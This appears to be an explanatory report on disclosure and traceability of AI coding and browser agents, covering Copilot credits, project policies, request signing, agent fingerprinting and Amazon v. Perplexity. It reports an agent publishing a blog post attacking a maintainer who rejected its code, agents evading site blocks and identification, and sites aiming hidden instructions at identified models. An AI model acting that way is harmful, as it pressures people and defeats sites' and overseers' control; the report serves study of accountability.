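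In June 2026, GitHub gave developers another reason to use the labelled agent. Its automatic release notes used to credit only Copilot for the agent's pull requests, but they now name the person first, as in "by @monalisa with @copilot" (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). A search for a person's pull requests now also includes those that Copilot opened for them (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). This makes an operator's work easier to find, but a researcher who wants only the person's own pull requests has to filter out Copilot's.

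### Credit for work Copilot hadn't done

In spring 2026 Microsoft damaged its own label for AI-assisted commits. In March its popular code editor, VS Code, gained a setting that could add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commit messages. The setting was off by default until 16 April, when Microsoft changed the default to "all", which was meant to credit Copilot for any AI-generated code, including short suggestions that complete a line.

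A bug then credited Copilot with suggestions that had come from other software. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the credit appeared even for users who had switched off the editor's AI features. According to heise online's *WTF*, some users deleted the credit by hand but found it back in the commit message after publishing. This could have caused problems for programmers whose employers forbid AI tools.

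Microsoft first narrowed the default to code from Copilot's chat and agent features. It later switched the setting off by default again, as Rudra reported for the website It's FOSS. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the original change, apologised on the forum Hacker News.

Some false credits remained in projects' histories. A team at 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to correct one commit. Rewriting an old commit message changes the identifiers of that commit and every commit built on it, so a team may reasonably leave a small mistake alone.

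A few false labels can make the true ones much less useful. Suppose developers made 200 of 1,000 commits with Copilot, and 150 of those carry the credit. If none of the other 800 do, every credit is true. If a bug adds the credit to 100 of those 800, only 150 of the 250 credits, or 60%, are true. Developers who did use Copilot while the bug was active can also claim that the bug added their credits.

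The bug probably also reduced the number of true credits. heise online advised readers who wanted certainty to turn the setting off, which also removes the credit from work Copilot has done. Even without the bug, "all" would have been a poor choice, because the same line could mean that Copilot had completed one variable name or written the whole program.

### Projects disagree about what to disclose

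The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses an "Assisted-by" line for AI help. The wording makes clear that a person is submitting the work. Its developers used to ask for the model's name too, but they dropped this to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies", as quoted by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. That objection is understandable, but with the name, maintainers could have searched for a model's commits if it turned out to make the same security mistake repeatedly.

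Hora and colleagues examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% explicitly make disclosure optional and the rest do not mention it. Projects also differ over where to disclose and what to include. Apache Kafka asks for a credit in the commit message, while the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any AI co-author lines and "take full ownership of every line".

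A missing credit on a Requests commit may therefore mean that the contributor followed the rules. The project's position makes some sense if the main worry is that people will blame the AI for bad code. But omitting the credit removes information that a reviewer could use. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes disclosure as a way to decide how closely to check a contribution, and quotes a project that wants disclosure for this reason.

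Some projects ask for more detail about AI use than a yes or no. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), PicoClaw requires contributors to choose among "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". These categories would distinguish a program written entirely by AI from one in which AI only completed a variable name, although they still rely on contributors to report their own AI use.

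A few policies also give contributors a reason to disclose AI use. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests when it suspects undisclosed use. In the earlier inequality, this is an attempt to keep L near zero and make p and S positive. It works only if maintainers treat disclosed AI work fairly, and they may also wrongly suspect someone who wrote every line by hand.

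Maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests "maybe automated" if they seem to come from an agent alone, and the project closes them after three days unless a real person responds. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit bad AI work on a public list that other projects can use. The list raises S for someone with a reputation under the listed account name.

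### How many agents leave a trace?

Most research on agents' pull requests uses *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. It covers OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests were found by searching for traces that these agents normally leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) lists some of the searches. The search for Devin used its [bot] account, and the search for Codex used branches (separate lines of work in a project) whose names began with "codex/".

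A branch name is free text, so a developer can rename a Codex branch or give handwritten code the Codex prefix. Codex accounts for 814,522 of the pull requests, or 87% of the dataset. Most of the best-known evidence on GitHub agents therefore depends on a self-declared label that the tool fills in by default. People have little reason to fake a Codex branch, so false entries may be rare, but the dataset can't include agents' pull requests if users removed the label.

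Khosravani and Mockus searched commits in more than 180 million code repositories, using data up to late 2025, and found 850,157 linked to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 28,154 (3.3%) had Anthropic's address as the author's email. Nearly all the others had a line in the commit message, such as a co-author credit. Khosravani and Mockus call the email match a "bot account" signal, but users can edit the author's email as well as the commit message.

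They then compared their results with *AIDev* for the months that both covered. *AIDev*'s pull-request data missed 79% of the projects where they had found Claude Code commits, while their commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 projects with Codex pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus explain that maintainers often combine a pull request's commits into one when they accept it, which can erase the agent's name from the project's history.

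An agent's behaviour can also look different depending on whether researchers study its pull requests or its commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A researcher who looked only at pull requests could conclude that Devin mainly builds new features.

Even combined, these searches can't tell us what share of agents' work is labelled, because they find only agents that left a trace. Configuration files give some idea of what the searches miss. Khosravani and Mockus found files with instructions for Claude in 21,078 projects, but could not link any commit to Claude in 7,671 of them. Some of those developers may never have used the agent, while others may have used it without crediting it.

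Voluntary disclosure looks rare. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) checked 19 scientific projects. In the median mainstream project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use, although all eight mainstream projects asked for it. The median for the eleven quantum-computing projects, most of which didn't ask, was 0.43%. One person can also skew such figures. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure.

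*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-quality AI output. About 14% disclosed AI use from the start, and fewer than 2% more did so after a maintainer asked. The sample isn't representative of AI contributions, since good ones wouldn't be in it and two projects supplied 42% of the cases. Maintainers may also have mislabelled some pull requests, since one recorded reason was simply that the code looked like AI.

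Hidden agents also make it harder to compare agents' work with people's. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) points out that developers submit agents' code from their own accounts, so *AIDev*'s sample of "human" pull requests may contain some of it. That paper and *AgenTag* (2026) both train software to recognise each agent from patterns in its work, using pull requests already known to come from a particular agent. The software may be less accurate when a person has edited the code or is trying to hide its origin.

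### Does disclosure make rejection more likely?

Maintainers accept agents' pull requests in the *AIDev* dataset significantly less often than people's, according to earlier work cited by *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026). But we can't attribute the difference to the label, because the agents may have written worse code or taken on different tasks. The paper itself found that facts about the submitter were the strongest predictors of acceptance for both agents' and people's pull requests.

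*On Autopilot?* (2026) shows why a single average acceptance rate can mislead. Among the developers who owned the most code in a project, maintainers accepted 89.7% of pull requests made without AI and 73.2% of those made with it. Among people who owned none of the code, AI-assisted pull requests did better, with up to 84.8% accepted, compared with 78.4% of those made without AI. If maintainers marked down anything with an AI credit, this second group's AI-assisted work should also have been accepted less often. However, this group may have used AI for easier jobs.

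When asked directly, reviewers say they are more cautious about AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without requesting an explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. For all eight kinds of change, they were less willing when AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests less and wanted clear statements of who owns the change.

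An experiment can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was presented as junior or senior and whether the commit message disclosed AI use.

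The AI disclosure did not detectably lower ratings of the author's competence. The change was −0.034 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.061. The senior label raised the same rating by 0.178, although the code was identical.

Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty there came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used it to write code. That difference could explain the results, but some Microsoft participants may not have noticed the disclosure. Among reviews with feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the code carried the AI label, and 7 of 236 did when it didn't. The Microsoft study also didn't test a fully autonomous agent, because its label always described a person who had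 used AI.

The surveys and the experiment don't necessarily conflict, because a reviewer can think that two pieces of code are equally good and still ask the AI user to explain theirs. An honest contributor who understands the code can answer with little effort, but someone who submits 50 unread pull requests a day would lose most of the time the agent had saved.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

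In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. According to Willison (2026), the pull request offered a minor speed improvement for a task marked "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the task was open only to human contributors (PC Gamer, *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*).

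The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

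The agent used an ordinary account, so readers had to work out what it was. Willison thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile. The emoji hinted that the agent ran on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, but only to someone who knew OpenClaw's crustacean theme. The blog post then made it almost certain that the author was an agent, but none of these clues revealed who operated it.

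A [bot] label would probably have changed little. Shambaugh recognised the agent without one and rejected its code, and the attack appeared on a separate blog, where GitHub's labels don't apply. He needed a person who could take the post down and explain why the agent had written it.

The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, and he switched it between several AI models. The article also reports that he apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication.

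We have only the operator's word for how independent the agent was. Even if he told the truth, he had given it the means to publish and left it unsupervised. He offered an explanation, which is part of what Bovens means by accountability, but he chose when to give it and which questions to answer. Because he was anonymous, nobody could easily impose a penalty beyond closing the agent's accounts. The press could name and question the operator of TomWikiAssist, the agent that edited Wikipedia a few weeks later.

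### What providers' terms and records add

The companies that sell coding agents mostly use their terms to limit their own responsibility for what the agents produce. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers and found that the providers generally let users keep the rights to the code and make them responsible for checking it. GitHub makes Copilot's users responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe other people's rights. Anthropic limits its total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater.

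Making the user responsible is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion and decides whether to keep it. Treude argues that this fits less well when an agent plans and carries out many steps by itself, because the terms treat whatever the agent does as the user's own act. Still, the user chose to run the agent and is usually the only person who could have stopped it in time. Being responsible also gives the user a reason to watch it.

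The terms do little for a person in Shambaugh's position, because they bind only the provider and its customer. He had no contract with either and didn't know who the customer was. A provider might identify the customer from its billing records, but someone must first find out which provider to ask. That is harder when an operator switches between models from different companies.

One clause in OpenAI's terms comes close to requiring a label, because it forbids users to represent output as human-generated when it wasn't. A developer who told a maintainer "I wrote this myself" about code that Codex wrote would break that rule. It is less clear that submitting the code from an ordinary account and saying nothing would break it. The maintainer would also have to rely on OpenAI to enforce the rule.

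Investigators who know an agent's operator may still need to know exactly what was running. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and settings, and the operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) checked the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models and agents. None recorded a digest covering all four components by default. A digest is a short code calculated from the contents of a file or record, which changes if the contents change.

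Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers by default for all or most of the combination. These numbers are useful, but a number can stay the same when part of what it covers changes. For instance, Google's Vertex AI saves numbered revisions that store some files only as addresses, so someone can replace the file at an address without changing the revision number.

The platforms also differed in whether they recorded who had approved a release. Of the 20 that build and release ordinary software, 13 kept the approver's identity and the time by default, compared with 8 of the 27 for models and agents. Azarang graded only what the documentation described, so a platform may record more than its grade shows. He graded every entry twice, the second time without access to his first results, and again found no platform with a complete digest by default.

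Copilot's session logs fill part of this gap by recording what the agent did on a particular task. They exist because GitHub runs the agent on its own servers. MJ Rathbun ran on its operator's virtual machine, so the operator could keep, edit or delete any record of the instructions it had on the day it wrote about Shambaugh.

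## Browser agents: signed requests, disguised visits and the law

An agent that works through its user's browser appears under the user's name, on GitHub and on any other website where people have accounts. Suppose Priya asks an agent to reorder printer ink, and the agent runs inside her browser, where she has already logged in to a shop. The browser sends the shop her login cookie from her home internet address, along with its usual user-agent string. The shop's server opens her account, with her saved card and delivery address, and logs a web session. The log is accurate, since it is Priya's account and she did ask for the ink, but it doesn't show that software chose the cartridge and placed the order.

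Older ways for software to identify itself on the web rely on the visitor's honesty. Each program declares its own user-agent string, and some have an innocent reason to send a misleading one. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if its developer would like websites to recognise the agent.

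A site can also use a file called robots.txt, a convention from 1994, to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. The site can write separate rules for each program by name, but the program's developer decides which name's rules it follows and whether it reads the file at all. The convention was meant for crawlers that copy many pages, so a developer can argue that it doesn't apply to an agent fetching one page for one person.

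Some developers publish the internet addresses their agents use so that websites can recognize them. This works less well when an agent runs on servers rented from a cloud company, whose other customers may use the same addresses, and it doesn't work at all when the agent runs on a user's laptop.

Few developers offer even these signals, which *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found for only seven of 30 agents. The Index relied heavily on documentation, so some agents with no documented default disclosure may still disclose that they are AI. But without documentation, website owners can't look up how to recognise them.

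### How an agent signs a request

Signed requests give the website something it can verify. The underlying standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), sets out how to sign parts of any web request. A working group at the IETF, which also published the DMARC standard for email, is adapting it for bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. If Priya's agent came from a developer at agent.example, it would work like this:

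1. The developer creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on agent.example.
2. The agent adds a header naming agent.example to its request and signs that header with the private key. It also signs the shop's domain name or the full page address, the times when the signature starts and expires, an identifier for the key, and a tag saying what the signature is for.
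3. The shop's server reads the header, fetches the public key from agent.example unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server applies the shop's own rule for agent.example. It might let the agent browse but not buy, limit how many pages it can request, or block it.

The site gets a reliable name under which it can keep records, as with DKIM in email. Until the third step succeeds, the name in the header is only self-declared, and the draft forbids sites from basing any policy on it.

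At minimum, the agent signs only the shop's domain name, so the same signature is valid for every page of the shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. Until then, anyone with a copy of the request could pass off other requests to that shop as the agent's, although the signature alone wouldn't get them into Priya's account. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the request's contents. Signing the contents is optional because most automated requests only fetch a page, and calculating a digest would slow down those that send data. A valid signature on an order for ink therefore may not cover the number of cartridges.

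A stolen key can also keep working after the developer removes it from agent.example. Sites may accept it until their saved copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example, and the protocol has no faster way to warn them.

### Who signs and who checks?

The working group's first version of the draft is dated 1 September 2026, and the draft could still change substantially. An early plan for the group set an April 2026 milestone for its standards. Meunier and Major had earlier merged two proposals into one.

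Developers have started implementing signed requests while the standard is still a draft. Slides from an IETF meeting in late 2025 list public code in five programming languages, along with 22 open issues. The current draft lets sites accept an older form of the header because some software still sends it.

ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the 2025 Index that signed its requests. Amazon's cloud division has since offered signing to agents that use its hosted browser. A website can check signatures itself or leave this to a company that screens its traffic. Cloudflare began checking them in 2025, and Amazon's cloud firewall can too. These services show that signing is practical, but not what share of agents' visits are signed.

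### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at the named address signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop would know that agent.example's software had visited, but not how many cartridges Priya had asked for.

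If something went wrong, the shop could complain to the developer, which might be able to find the customer and the instruction in its records. But the protocol doesn't require the developer to keep such records or answer the complaint.

A request can carry more than one signature. If Priya's agent ran in a browser hosted by another company, both that company and the agent's developer could sign, and one signature could cover the other. The shop would then have evidence that both had contributed to the request. But Meunier and Major warn that the signatures don't express "authorization, delegation, or consent", which the shop would most like to confirm before charging Priya's card.

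In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a separate IETF session on tracing agents' actions. Such sessions often test whether there is enough interest to start a new working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its public history of the proposal includes no reason. The IETF may have disliked the idea, or thought that it wasn't ready or overlapped with other work.

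Signing also does little to stop an operator from hiding. An operator whose domain gets a bad reputation can abandon it and register another. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

A shop can't refuse every unsigned request, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs and it would turn away nearly all its human customers. A site can reasonably require signatures on an API or a separate entry point for agents, where it doesn't expect people. On its ordinary pages it has to admit unsigned visitors, and any agent that doesn't sign its requests arrives among them.

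### Would a few companies control the gate?

Critics of schemes like this worry that a few intermediaries would decide which agents can use the web. Most small websites won't investigate thousands of agent developers, so they will probably use a list from the company that screens their traffic. A new developer could sign every request correctly and still be blocked on much of the web. The intermediary might also have commercial reasons to favour some agents. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, which makes its own agents.

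The engineers who planned the working group shared this worry and wanted to avoid creating new choke points or raising barriers to new bots and sites. The draft therefore lets anyone with a domain publish a key without registering with Cloudflare or making an arrangement with each website. Any site can check the signature itself. The protocol also provides no way for sites to share their opinions of an agent with each other.

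That is a good answer to the fear that only approved companies could sign, but a weaker one to the fear that sites would admit only approved companies. The draft deliberately lets each site decide whom to trust, and sites can buy that judgement from an intermediary. Email developed similarly. Anyone can authenticate a mail server, but Google and Microsoft decide whether a large share of the world's mail reaches an inbox.

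Still, intermediaries already have this power without signatures. They block visitors whose addresses or behaviour look suspicious, and a small developer may struggle to show that its agent isn't the one causing trouble. A signature at least gives the developer a name under which to build a record and appeal. I expect signing to make intermediaries' decisions more accurate but not to reduce their power.

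### Can a site recognise an agent that doesn't sign?

Wang and colleagues' classifier, which distinguished seven agents from 56 student volunteers, suggests that a site can often tell an agent from a person. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether a site that has decided a visitor is an agent can also work out which language model is driving it.

The researchers gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 600 research questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes, so differences in behaviour should have come from the models. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers trained a classifier on half the tasks, validated it on a quarter and tested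 it on the remaining quarter. The classifier didn't use internet addresses or user-agent strings.

They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Suppose that 100 test sessions come from one model, and the classifier attributes 120 sessions to that model, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its attributions that are right, is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the model's sessions that it finds, is 90%. Then

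F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82.

A classifier that attributed every session to the same model would have perfect recall for that model, but its low precision would give it a poor F1 score.

The best score was 96.1%, for the model Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the two sets of Wikipedia questions. The worst was 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. Random guessing would score about 7%. The average over all models and tasks, about 75%, is a better guide to what a site could expect than the 96% for the easiest case.

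The classifier also needed many recorded events to score well. Its average score was 27% after ten events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. A shopping agent that compares several products may produce that many, but an agent that opens a forum thread, pastes a reply and leaves may not.

### What happens when the agent changes

Timing was the most useful clue, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. When Lugoloobi and colleagues altered the agents' timing, the classifier became much less accurate. After they retrained it on sessions with the altered timing, it regained most of its lost accuracy by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked.

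Changing the agents' browsing routine had a similar effect. On one shopping set, the score fell from 91.7% to 44.3%, then rose to 95.5% after retraining. This test probably covered fewer than 14 models, because the individual scores for all 14 on that set ranged from 45.4% to 92.1% and so could not average 91.7%.

These results favour a site that keeps retraining, but it needs examples of the new behaviour labelled with the correct model. The site can get these by running popular agents itself, though it can't easily do so for an agent that an operator has privately modified.

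Changing the harness caused more difficulty. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on the other, though training on both brought its score back to 74–81%. A site that has studied only one of two products built on the same model may therefore not recognise that the other is related.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could detect a model it hadn't been trained on. They left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier separated its sessions from those of the other models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.6 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored only 0.38 on one of the shopping sets, and the classifier tended to mistake it for a model it had been trained on.

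The study included no human visitors, so its scores don't show how often a site would mistake a person for an agent. If agents made 1,000 of 100,000 visits, and a detector caught 95% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of people, a site that blocked every flagged visitor would block 950 agents and 990 people. The site could instead ask flagged visitors to prove they are human, as Reddit does with suspicious accounts, but a person can pass the check and hand control back to the agent.

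Identifying the model also doesn't identify the operator. If a site knows that GPT-5.4 wrote a fraudulent review, any of the model's enormous number of customers could be responsible. The site could block or slow down that model, but this would punish everyone else who uses it.

### The privacy cost of looking for agents

A site that identifies agents by their behaviour has to record every visitor's behaviour, since it has no way to pick out the agents beforehand. It would also log the typing rhythm and clicks of people who never use an agent.

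Identifying an agent's model also creates risks for its user. A malicious site that knows which model is visiting can choose hidden instructions known to work on that model, and show ordinary content to everyone else. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that auditors using a different model might never see the attack. A site could also run up the user's bill by serving pages that make an expensive model do a lot of unnecessary work. The agent has no direct sign that anyone is identifying it.

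Signing raises the same problem in a milder form, because the developer chooses to reveal the agent's published identity. Signing reveals that identity to every site, and a site may be able to guess the model from it. A careful developer might therefore hesitate to sign requests to unfamiliar sites, even if its agent has nothing to hide.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has taken Perplexity, an AI startup, to court over an agent that Amazon says didn't identify itself. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

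Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, traced the dispute mainly to Comet's user-agent string, which didn't show when the Assistant was active. Perplexity had chosen to leave that information out. With it, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed to use Amazon's store.

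According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it. In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification and interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon sued in November.

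Perplexity replied that the Assistant acts for the user. It said that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025). In court it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. On this view, the software has no intentions apart from the user's, so the site is dealing with its own customer.

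The comparison with Safari is fair for the login, but the Assistant, unlike Safari, also chooses the product. Amazon argued that the Assistant differed from an ordinary browser because it could act by itself, and that its actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them.

### What the courts decided

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. According to Bloomberg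 Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), the order requires Perplexity to stop making purchases on Amazon for its users.

The order never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals then put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. Smith reasoned that the law concerns access by a person or company and that the Assistant is a tool, so the question was who used it to enter Amazon's computers. The user's browser fetched the pages and the Assistant passed on screenshots, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win on this point.

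Neither of the main earlier cases fitted well. In one, the Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to have messages sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In the other, a district court had declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser add-on that passively copied what Facebook showed its users. The Assistant does more than copy pages, but it acts from the user's computer.

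The court also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, customers who asked the Assistant to shop might be guilty of helping it commit a crime. Because the law is mainly a criminal statute, judges resolve real ambiguities in favour of the accused.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which the court considered a rather abstract injury. Amazon also cited security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

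The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the evidence so far, which doesn't establish that agents may disguise their visits. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or if it exercised more control over the Assistant. It also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

The reasoning may still influence how companies build agents. An agent that runs on its developer's servers contacts the shop directly, so the developer would find it harder to argue that only the user had access. A developer whose agent runs on the user's computer has a better defence, and the agent is also harder for the shop to recognise.

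### Amazon turns to its terms of service

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported the request and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

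Despite the uncertainty, this case differs from most cases of covert agents on Wikipedia and Reddit, because Amazon knows which customer account placed each order and probably has a name, an address and a payment card for it. Amazon can hold the customer to its terms. It lacks a convenient way to hold the agent's developer responsible, and it has little commercial reason to punish thousands of paying customers instead.

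Amazon's case against Perplexity had returned to the district court, with no final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the previous evening. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords or payment methods, and Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. The block shows that Amazon could recognise at least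 some visits by an agent that, according to Amazon, carried no label.

An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The second demand gives developers a reason not to meet the first. If Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself, L in the earlier inequality is the value of all the shopping the agent could have done on Amazon. Amazon would give developers a better reason to be open if it admitted labelled agents on conditions such as a spending limit or the customer's confirmation of each order.

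Amazon has legitimate reasons to be careful with customers' accounts, but it also has a competing interest because it offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool, "Buy For Me," that lets people buy from other brands within its app. A shop can use the same label to manage security risks and to exclude a rival.

### What disclosure laws require

Some laws require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but mainly to people rather than websites. California's bot law, in force since 1 July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the bot's user aims to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable.

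The law would therefore cover a bot that poses as a satisfied customer to sell a worthless product. It probably wouldn't have covered the accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit, even if the people they deceived had been in California, because the researchers were trying to change opinions rather than sell something or win votes.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, and those who use AI to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The text doesn't have to be disclosed if a person has reviewed it and someone takes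 editorial responsibility for it. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

A fine of that size would hurt a large provider much more than losing an account. The fine is less of a threat to an anonymous operator who runs a downloadable model and removes the disclosure, because a regulator would first have to find that person.

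Neither law clearly requires an agent to identify itself to a web server. When Priya's agent orders ink, it deals with the shop's software, and the only person it talks to is Priya, who already knows it is an AI. If the agent wrote to the shop's customer service to demand a refund, an employee might read the message, and Article 50 would be much more likely to apply.
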